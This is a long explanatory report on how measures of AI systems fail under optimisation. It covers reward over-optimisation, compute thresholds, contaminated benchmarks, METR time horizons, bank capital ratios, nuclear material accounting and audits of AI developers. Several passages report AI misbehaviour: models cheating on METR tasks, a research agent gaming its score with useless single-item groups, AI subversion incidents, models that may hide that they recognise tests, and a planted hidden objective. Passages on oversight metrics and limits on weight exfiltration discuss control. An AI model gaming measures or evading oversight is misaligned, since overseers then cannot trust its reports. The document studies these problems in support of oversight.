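With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true quality of about 0.90. Choosing the best of 1,400 raises it to 1.25, close to the maximum, but choosing the best of 60,000 lowers it to 1.16. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers before testing it on 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

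They also prove the formula for regressional Goodhart given earlier. Under that formula, expected quality always rises with the proxy score, so the decline they observed must come from a different type of noise or from one of the other mechanisms.

More data and larger proxies both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the researchers optimised a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, quality peaked at almost the same d. This is some evidence that more capable systems don't always exploit their measure more, but the researchers compared only two sizes of model from the GPT-3 series, which is now very old.

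Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on the preference data, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results. A correction to discourage longer answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

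Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats training as a search for the best of many random draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. This leads to the bound

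gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. If every answer were relevant and K were large enough not to matter, an increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only about 37%. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. Less optimisation wastes some of the data, and more of it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

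For the smallest proxy in their experiments, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and log M explained 99.0%. When they made the labels noisy, log M did slightly better than its square root. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Their gold standard was an AI model with 70 billion parameters, so they have yet to test the formula with human preferences.

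### Training compute

Training compute is a cruder measure, and deliberately so, much as a bank's leverage ratio ignores how risky each loan is. A developer can estimate it before training begins, with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

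The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training Meta's model took almost four times the European threshold but well under the Californian one.

These compute thresholds lose their meaning even if nobody tries to get around them. If developers become three times more efficient each year, roughly the historical rate, after three years they need 3³ = 27 times less compute to reach the same capability. Matching a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 3.7 × 10²³, far below the threshold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a change of regime, because lawmakers relied on a relationship between compute and capability that held for one generation of models.

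*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking this change directly, as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. If efficiency tripled in a year, the reduction would be 67%. The correction would only be as good as the test used to produce the score.

Training compute also leaves out the reasoning a model does when someone uses it. A model of this type needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve a much harder problem. Its training compute stays the same. The rule of thumb is also less accurate for training by trial and error, in which a model generates many answers that the developer discards.

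A regulator can still use a threshold to identify the companies with enough resources to build the most capable models, and as a clear reason to ask for further checks. The threshold is a much weaker guide to what a particular model can do, and a model below it may need the same checks.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark results to show progress. Many of the tasks are on the internet, so they can end up in models' training data. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of several standard benchmarks had inadvertently been included in the training data. A higher score might then mean that a model had become better at the task or that it had seen the questions before.

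SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most widely quoted tests of coding ability. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, checked by human engineers, and a program scores each solution by running tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

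The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that remembers the published solution will pass, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, which it also audited later the same year.

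Scores also become uninformative when models approach the maximum. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this point on all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations. A company can learn from such a result that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is.

Even a sound benchmark may measure something narrower than its name suggests. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that GPT-4 made headlines by passing the bar exam, but practising law is different from passing the exam. Their main argument is about who chooses the tests. Companies and governments often describe AI evaluations in the language of technical standards, which experts normally agree on through a recognised body, but an evaluation need not go through any such process. Unlike Volkswagen, which had to work around a test set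 by somebody else, the companies that sell AI help to design the tests. They also use the results as advertising and as evidence for or against regulation.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is less likely to hit a ceiling than a percentage score. It is the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR records how long people take on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

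This scale has no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure as far as its tasks extend. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Cheating caused a different problem the next month. METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. An evaluator can count these attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and each choice measures something slightly different. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30.

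| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Success rate | Is eight hours within the 50% horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40/100 | 40% | No |
| Left out | 40/70 | 57% | Yes |
| Success | 70/100 | 70% | Yes |

The first figure is the most useful to an employer who wants the work done properly. The last may be closer to what a security team needs to know, since finding a way around a rule is itself an ability. Leaving the cheating out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may have cheated because it couldn't do them. METR published all three values, so readers could see how much the result depended on how cheating was counted.

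### Do the proposed repairs work?

Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another. For an automated hiring system, these might be accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and consistent performance with new kinds of applicants. They oppose combining the measures into one score, because an improvement on one could then hide a decline on another.

The benefit of averaging scores depends on how independent their errors are. If the firm that tested its agents had averaged four scores, each with independent noise of the same variance as quality, the noise variance would fall to a quarter, and an average score of 4 would imply an expected quality of 4 / (1 + 1/4) = 3.2 instead of 2. If all four tests shared the same error, the expected quality would still be 2. Four coding benchmarks drawn from the same public websites may be closer to this case.

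*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that had to sort items into a hierarchy of groups and was scored on how coherent the groups were. The agent found that it could raise its score by making more and smaller groups, until many at the lower levels contained a single item, which made them perfectly coherent but useless. To prevent this, the developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the groups were. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once.

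The paper concludes that the criteria really did conflict and that further tuning would not have helped. The extra measures exposed this conflict, which the coherence score had hidden, but somebody still had to decide how much coherence to give up for usable groups. Training usually requires the same decision, because a developer must combine several measures into one reward, which the model can then exploit. A measure used neither in training nor in choosing between versions avoids this problem, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did, but it becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to make a change.

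Gasser and colleagues would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone had checked it again. They list several warning signs to look for in the meantime:

- scores that suddenly reach the maximum
- leading models whose results become hard to tell apart
- gains on a benchmark that don't appear in real use
- test questions in the training data

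Expiry dates suit slow changes such as the drift in training compute, and the European Commission already has the power to amend its threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold that the Commission reviews every two years would be nine times too high by each review, which may be tolerable for a first filter. Expiry dates are much less useful against a model that learns to exploit a score within a single training run. They also interrupt the record of scores, because evaluators can't compare this year's score on a new test with last year's on an old one unless they run both tests for a while.

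Evaluators need evidence from outside a measure to tell whether it still works. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was the wrong shape by just over two microns. The instruments that checked the mirror before launch were badly calibrated, and nobody made an effective independent check. For AI, the outside evidence would come largely from how systems perform in use. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

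Chan and colleagues, who are concerned with the automation of AI research, propose measuring oversight as well as AI. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They treat oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools, separately because a company may have capacity that it doesn't use. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with reviews, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than people can check. For example, if the work that needs review rises from 1,000 hours a month to 4,000 while completed review rises from 800 hours to 2,400, oversight triples but the gap grows from 200 hours to 1,600.

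They suggest 14 metrics, and several of them bear directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | Share of deliberately planted sabotage that a company's checks catch | Whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without instructions |
| Researchers' time | Hours that staff spend on review and other work | How carefully they review |
| Later defects | Share of AI-produced work that proves faulty, by level of review | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
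| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | Attempts that nobody detected |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Whether staff follow the list |

These metrics come closer than a benchmark to what an overseer needs to know, but Goodhart's law applies to them too. A company under pressure to report few incidents can do so by looking for them less carefully. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together, and suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive ones confidentially.

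The number of incidents found, for example, means little unless we also know what share of planted sabotage the checks catch. If a company finds nine real incidents in a year when its checks catch 90% of planted ones, the true number is probably about ten. If it finds six the next year, when its checks catch only 40%, the true number is probably about 15. Both estimates assume that real incidents are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is doubtful when a system is trying to avoid detection.

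## Where have simple checks on complex systems worked, and why?

Some measures even cruder than a benchmark score have been useful. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, a ratio that ignored almost everything about a large bank's business better predicted whether the bank would fail than the official ratio designed to reflect its risks. Nuclear inspectors have relied for decades on weighing, counting and sealing. The well-documented limits of both methods help explain when a simple check is enough.

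### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, so it is how much the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a number that is supposed to reflect its risk, so that safer assets count for less.

Suppose a bank has £40 billion of government bonds, £40 billion of mortgages and £20 billion of company loans. Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, gave these assets risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%, so the risk-weighted total is 0 + 20 + 20 = £40 billion. With £3.2 billion of capital, the bank just meets the required 8%. But its leverage ratio, which is capital divided by unweighted assets, is only 3.2%, and a 4% fall in the value of its assets would make it insolvent.

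Critics of Basel I objected that it encouraged banks to keep the riskiest loans within each category, since these paid more and needed no extra capital. Regulators responded with finer risk weights and eventually let banks calculate many of them with their own models. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) traces the growth of the rules from 30 pages in Basel I to 347 in Basel II and 616 in Basel III, and the rise in the number of calculations for a large bank from single figures to several million. Using their own models also gave banks control of the measurement. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, a central banker said that once a regulator had accepted a bank's model, the system was "essentially self-regulatory".

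Haldane and Madouros, both then at the Bank of England, studied about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Later, 37 of them collapsed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

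But among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio helped predict which banks failed and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to model, or that the leverage ratio may have stopped being a useful predictor because American banks already had to meet a minimum ratio.

### Why ignoring information can help

A model with many adjustable numbers can fit past data closely by treating accidents as patterns. It then makes poor predictions, because the next set of accidents will be different. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

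prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a model is too simple. Variance is how much the model's predictions change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the error that no model can remove. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance than a complex one, so it can predict more accurately when data are scarce.

They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. A curve with many bends fits 30 noisy readings most closely, but a smooth curve with only a few terms best predicts the rest of the year. Even a curve that is too simple predicts better than a very flexible one.

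Haldane and Madouros found the same effect with bank failures. They built a model from five standard indicators of a bank's health and tested it on banks that weren't used to fit it. When they fitted it to 100 banks, it did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquid assets.

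Crises are rare, so data on them are scarce. Aikman and colleagues simulated long histories of company defaults from records for 1920–2011. When a model set a bank's capital requirement using only the latest five years of data, losses exceeded the bank's capital about once in 100 years, although the regulatory target was once in 1,000. After a few quiet years, the last crisis was no longer in the model's data, so the capital requirement fell. Fixed weights did better, even when the researchers adjusted them to require the same average capital. The model did much better with about 20 years of data or with a floor on its estimates. It also did better than fixed weights on the riskiest loans, although it required much more capital for them.

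### How strong is the evidence for the leverage ratio?

Aikman and colleagues also repeated the comparison of large banks with a bigger sample, in which 42 banks failed and 74 survived. The best dividing line was a leverage ratio of 4.15%, which caught 74% of the failures but flagged 35% of the survivors. At those rates, it would flag about 31 failing banks and 26 sound ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. The researchers chose the line after they knew which banks had failed, so these figures overstate how well it would have worked in 2006.

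They note that the risk-weighted ratios from 2006 still used the Basel I method, which had only a few categories. The leverage ratio therefore beat a fairly simple set of weights, and the crisis data don't show how the millions of calculations under Basel II would have performed. The evidence against those calculations comes from the simulations.

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that banks will adapt to it. If the minimum is 4%, a bank needs £4 of capital for every £100 of assets, whether it holds safe bonds that pay 3% or risky loans that pay 8%. A bank at the limit can raise its income only by choosing the loans. An 8% risk-weighted rule would require £8 for the loans and nothing for the bonds. A bank that must meet both rules needs £4 for the bonds and £8 for the loans, so each rule covers a gap in the other. Haldane and Madouros accept the objection and suggest putting the two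 rules on a more equal footing.

Later work at the Bank of England also favours combining a few measures. *The more the merrier?* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) tested simple thresholds on banks' capital and liquidity, separately and together. In a post about the paper, Buckmann and colleagues say the results generally support using a small set of different metrics. Aikman and colleagues tried a sequence of four yes-or-no questions, which caught 82% of the banks that failed but also flagged half of those that survived. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was only 1.7%, but missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6% and large holdings of subprime mortgages.

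The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, cites the American bank failures of March 2023 as evidence for the leverage ratio. The banks held large amounts of government and mortgage bonds, which needed little or no capital under the risk weights, and these bonds lost value when interest rates rose. But Silicon Valley Bank, the largest of them, had reported a leverage ratio of about 8% a few months earlier. The ratio missed most of the losses on its bonds because accounting rules let the bank value most of them at roughly what it had paid, so those losses didn't reduce its reported capital.

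### Counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over bank regulators, because chemical processing neither creates nor destroys plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civil plants to weapons. For each part of a plant and each period, it uses a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

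The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing. In practice, some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for material lost while making the bomb.

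Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects the error in a plutonium balance at this type of plant to have a standard deviation of about 1% of throughput. For 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. If errors are normally distributed, they must set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and the true loss must be another 1.645 above that threshold. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard deviations. To detect a loss of 8 kg, they need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg (8 / 3.29), or 0.03% of throughput. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, they can reliably detect only losses of about 263 kg or more. Losing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from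 5% to about 6%, so the annual balance is almost useless for detecting a loss of that size.

More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, so a standard deviation of 1% is about 1.5 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg is more than five standard deviations. Inspectors would catch that loss about 98% of the time, even with the alarm threshold set high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%. This calculation ignores the error in measuring the material still in the pipes and tanks, which can be large. Frequent balances also help less with slow losses, because a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every week and the errors add up.

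Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a canister, they can count canisters and check seals on later visits, while cameras record whether anybody has moved them. Inspectors can then remeasure a random sample. If someone had emptied 4 of 200 canisters, inspectors would need to open 87 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

Material accounts have exposed problems. In 2005 a discrepancy in the accounts at the Sellafield site in England led staff to inspect a sealed concrete cell with a camera. A broken pipe had leaked about 83,000 litres of liquid, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, probably over several months. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA took its own samples, and their composition indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once.

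The accounts cover only what a country declares, so they did not reveal Iraq's secret weapons programme, which relied largely on undeclared facilities. Inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with wider rights of access and environmental sampling, so that inspectors could look for undeclared plants.

### When safeguards cause accidents

A seal on a canister hardly affects the plant, but other safeguards become part of the system they protect. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such safeguards can make an accident more likely in some systems.

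Perrow was concerned with systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts interact in ways operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack for recovery. He thought that serious accidents were inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems with both properties, such as nuclear power stations. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly predictable, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department rarely brings down another within minutes.

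At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Although the reactor had shut down automatically within seconds, its fuel kept producing heat, and about half of the core melted.

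The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966 after a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had added the plate and others like it at a late stage to protect the reactor in an accident.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a well-run nuclear power station were all complex and tightly coupled, yet they had very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In quiet periods the crew followed the normal chain of command, but when the pace increased, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions.

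We can't tell from this research how much each practice contributed, because the group chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents and thought that Perrow's theory explained them better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to stop them on the runway, though an optimist could cite his intervention as evidence that the system had enough safeguards.

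How much another safeguard helps depends largely on whether it can fail for the same reason as the existing ones. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If a shared fault also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about once in 900, and a third safeguard with the same fault would barely improve on that. Aircraft carrier crews have many chances to discover shared faults because they land aircraft every day, unlike operators facing an accident for the first time.

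### Which conditions hold for AI?

These cases suggest five conditions under which a simple check can be enough:

- There is a conserved or countable quantity, such as plutonium.
- The overseer can measure it independently of the party being overseen, as the IAEA did in North Korea.
- It changes slowly compared with the time between checks.
- Harm builds up visibly before it becomes serious.
- Stopping is safe, which it wasn't at Three Mile Island without cooling.

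A measure that meets only some of these conditions can still give a useful warning. The leverage ratio gave one, even though bank losses can stay hidden for years. But a regulator who relied on it alone would have missed the trouble at Wachovia.

The conditions apply very differently to the chips that run AI, the weights that make up a trained model, the permissions its operator gives it, and its behavior.

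| Condition | Chips | Model weights | Permissions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable or conserved | Countable | No, since copying leaves the original intact | Countable | Mostly not |
| Independent measurement | Yes, with access to the site | Partly, by watching network traffic | Yes, unless the agent can edit them | Partly |
| Slow change | Usually months | Only if the operator limits transfers | Can change in seconds | Can change in seconds |
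| Visible build-up of harm | Large clusters are visible, their use is not | Rarely after a theft | Excess access is visible | Sometimes |
| Safe stop | Usually | Not for stolen copies | Usually | Depends on the task |

AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. An inspector could count 100,000 of them with almost no measurement error and compare the result with the manufacturer's sales records. If 1,000 were missing, the count would show it. The inspector would still need a way to find undeclared data centres, as in Iraq, and a count wouldn't reveal what the chips are computing. Chips also have no stable threshold like the 8 kg used for plutonium, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, while physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

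A material balance can't detect stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave nothing missing. But a developer can measure and limit the data leaving the computers that hold them. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a full copy would take 81 days to leave. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to about 20 days, which is still long enough for a weekly check. The limit works only if it covers every route out, and a company that serves millions of customers may need to send out far more than 10 gigabytes a day.

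Permissions are easier to check. The payroll firm can read them from its own access system without asking the agent, and compare them each night with an approved list. The check is no longer independent if the agent has administrator rights, because the agent could then change both its permissions and the record of them. Even an accurate list shows only what the agent is allowed to do, and an agent can do a lot of damage within those limits.

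Behaviour meets the fewest conditions, because no quantity is conserved when an agent gives bad advice or writes a subtle error into a program. The firm can improve this by routing important actions through something it can count. If the agent can pay wages only from one account, and the firm puts in £1.25 million each month, the agent can't pay out more than that. But if it pays one employee £200 that belongs to another, the total will still be correct.

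## What can audits of AI developers find?

A company's accounts, like the payroll firm's wage bill, can have a correct total even when individual entries are wrong. Accountants have developed ways to check the entries behind such totals, and several governments and AI companies now want something similar for AI. But auditors of AI developers have far fewer agreed standards to apply, and far fewer records that outsiders can confirm, than financial auditors do.

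### How a financial audit gives assurance

Financial auditors don't check every transaction. They aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to change the decisions of somebody who relies on them. Auditors often set the threshold for this at around 5% of pre-tax profit.

Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it £200 million, and the auditor treats an overstatement of £10 million as material. The auditor can pick individual pounds at random from the total and examine the invoice each one belongs to. If £10 million of the total, or 5%, were fictitious, a sample of 59 pounds would have about a 5% chance of missing all of it, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. So if all 59 turn out to be genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overstatement is below £10 million, however many invoices there are.

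Auditors also test internal controls, such as a rule that nobody may both add a supplier and approve its payments. They combine the two kinds of evidence in a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and assumes that an error will arise and the controls will miss it, detection risk must be 5%, which requires a sample of 59 items. If the controls would catch half of all errors, a detection risk of 10% is enough and the sample shrinks to 45.

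This makes audits affordable, but it means auditors trust the controls instead of checking some of the transactions. Auditors also need evidence from sources the company doesn't control. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Checking more of those documents wouldn't have shown whether the bank had the money.

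### When auditors check the paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors relied far too much on systems of control. In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't judge every operation or lecture, so they examined the systems by which these organisations supervised themselves. Power called this the control of control. To pass, an organisation had to produce things an auditor could inspect, such as written procedures and signed forms.

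Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may keep the audit apart from its real work, so that one office fills in the forms and everybody else carries on as before. Or the audit may displace the work, as when teachers spend their evenings documenting lessons instead of preparing them. He also noticed that a failed audit rarely discredits auditing. After a scandal, people blame the auditors involved and ask for more audits.

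His book interprets an institution and doesn't measure how often audits fail, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI audit is to produce only paperwork. It does suggest that the danger is greatest where the real activity is hard to judge and documents about it are easy to produce.

### What carries over to AI

Financial auditing methods work quite well on claims about what a developer does. Suppose a developer claims that a person reviews every serious alert within an hour. An auditor can draw 59 serious alerts at random from the log. If someone reviewed all of them in time, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all serious alerts were reviewed late or not at all. Auditors can also check some claims against outside records. For example, an auditor could compare a developer's list of training runs with the bills from its cloud provider, much as a financial auditor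 checks a company's records with its bank.

Claims about the model itself are harder to audit. An auditor can check a sale against the customer's records, but there are no equivalent records for the claim that a model doesn't deceive its users, and no complete list of inputs to sample from. Materiality is also difficult to define. Auditors can compare financial errors by amount, but one answer that helps somebody make a weapon may matter more than a million rude ones.

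Existing standards mostly concern management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both describe how an organisation should assign responsibility, document risks and review them. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows them and still know little about how dangerous its models are, which is the outcome Power feared.

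Developers are helping to write more specific rules. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants to turn its experience into practices that independent assessors can use in different countries. It has also published four areas it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives companies time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is normal practice for security flaws, but it is also another case of those being assessed helping to design the assessment, which Abdu and Jacobs had criticised in AI evaluation generally.

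### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that what auditors can find depends heavily on what they are allowed to see. It distinguishes access to a model's answers, to its internals, and to information about how the company built and uses it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
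| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read outputs | Failures that no test input triggers |
| Internals ("white-box") | Examine the weights and internal activity, retrain a copy | How the company trained the model and where it uses it |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read code, training data and incident records, interview people | Whatever nobody recorded or will talk about |

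Queries are cheap, resemble what users do, and don't need the developer's consent if the model has been released. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

Audits are bad at finding rare failures. If the payroll agent completes 10,000 random test tasks without a serious mistake, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, an agent given ten million tasks a month by the vendor's customers could still fail about 3,000 times a month. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real work and the agent treats both alike. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that the second assumption is becoming less reliable, because it expects more capable models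 to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, rather than guess, and can briefly retrain a copy to check whether the model still has an ability it refuses to use. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, teams looked for an objective planted in a model, and only the team limited to queries failed to find it. These methods give an auditor more ways to look for problems, but none of them guarantees a result.

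Auditors can learn things from a developer's documents that they can't learn by testing the model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gives the example of a model that does well in a test of whether it resists shutdown. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports his argument that only someone with access to the training data and records can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

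Evaluators often get a level of access between these. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought and received answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

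An audit's findings also depend on how the model is set up for testing. OpenAI warns in its guidance for outside evaluations that a claim about what a model can do is only as strong as the effort made to draw that ability out. A standard test program allows fair comparisons between systems, but it can understate a model's abilities if the program lacks features that would help with the task. An auditor who reports that a model failed at a task therefore has to explain how hard they tried to get it to succeed.

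Developers resist wider access partly because model weights and training methods are valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, using its equipment, so that the weights never leave. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting both sides.

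Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) turned these differences into a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 resembles the outside evaluations that companies already arrange, with limited time and access. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2, which examines more non-public information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 means continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors, which might be enough to support a treaty between states. The scale helps readers tell a brief test from a long investigation when both are called independent audits.

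### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates that it uses the software.

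The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a poor result and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination apply.

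*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) studied the law's early results. Its 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

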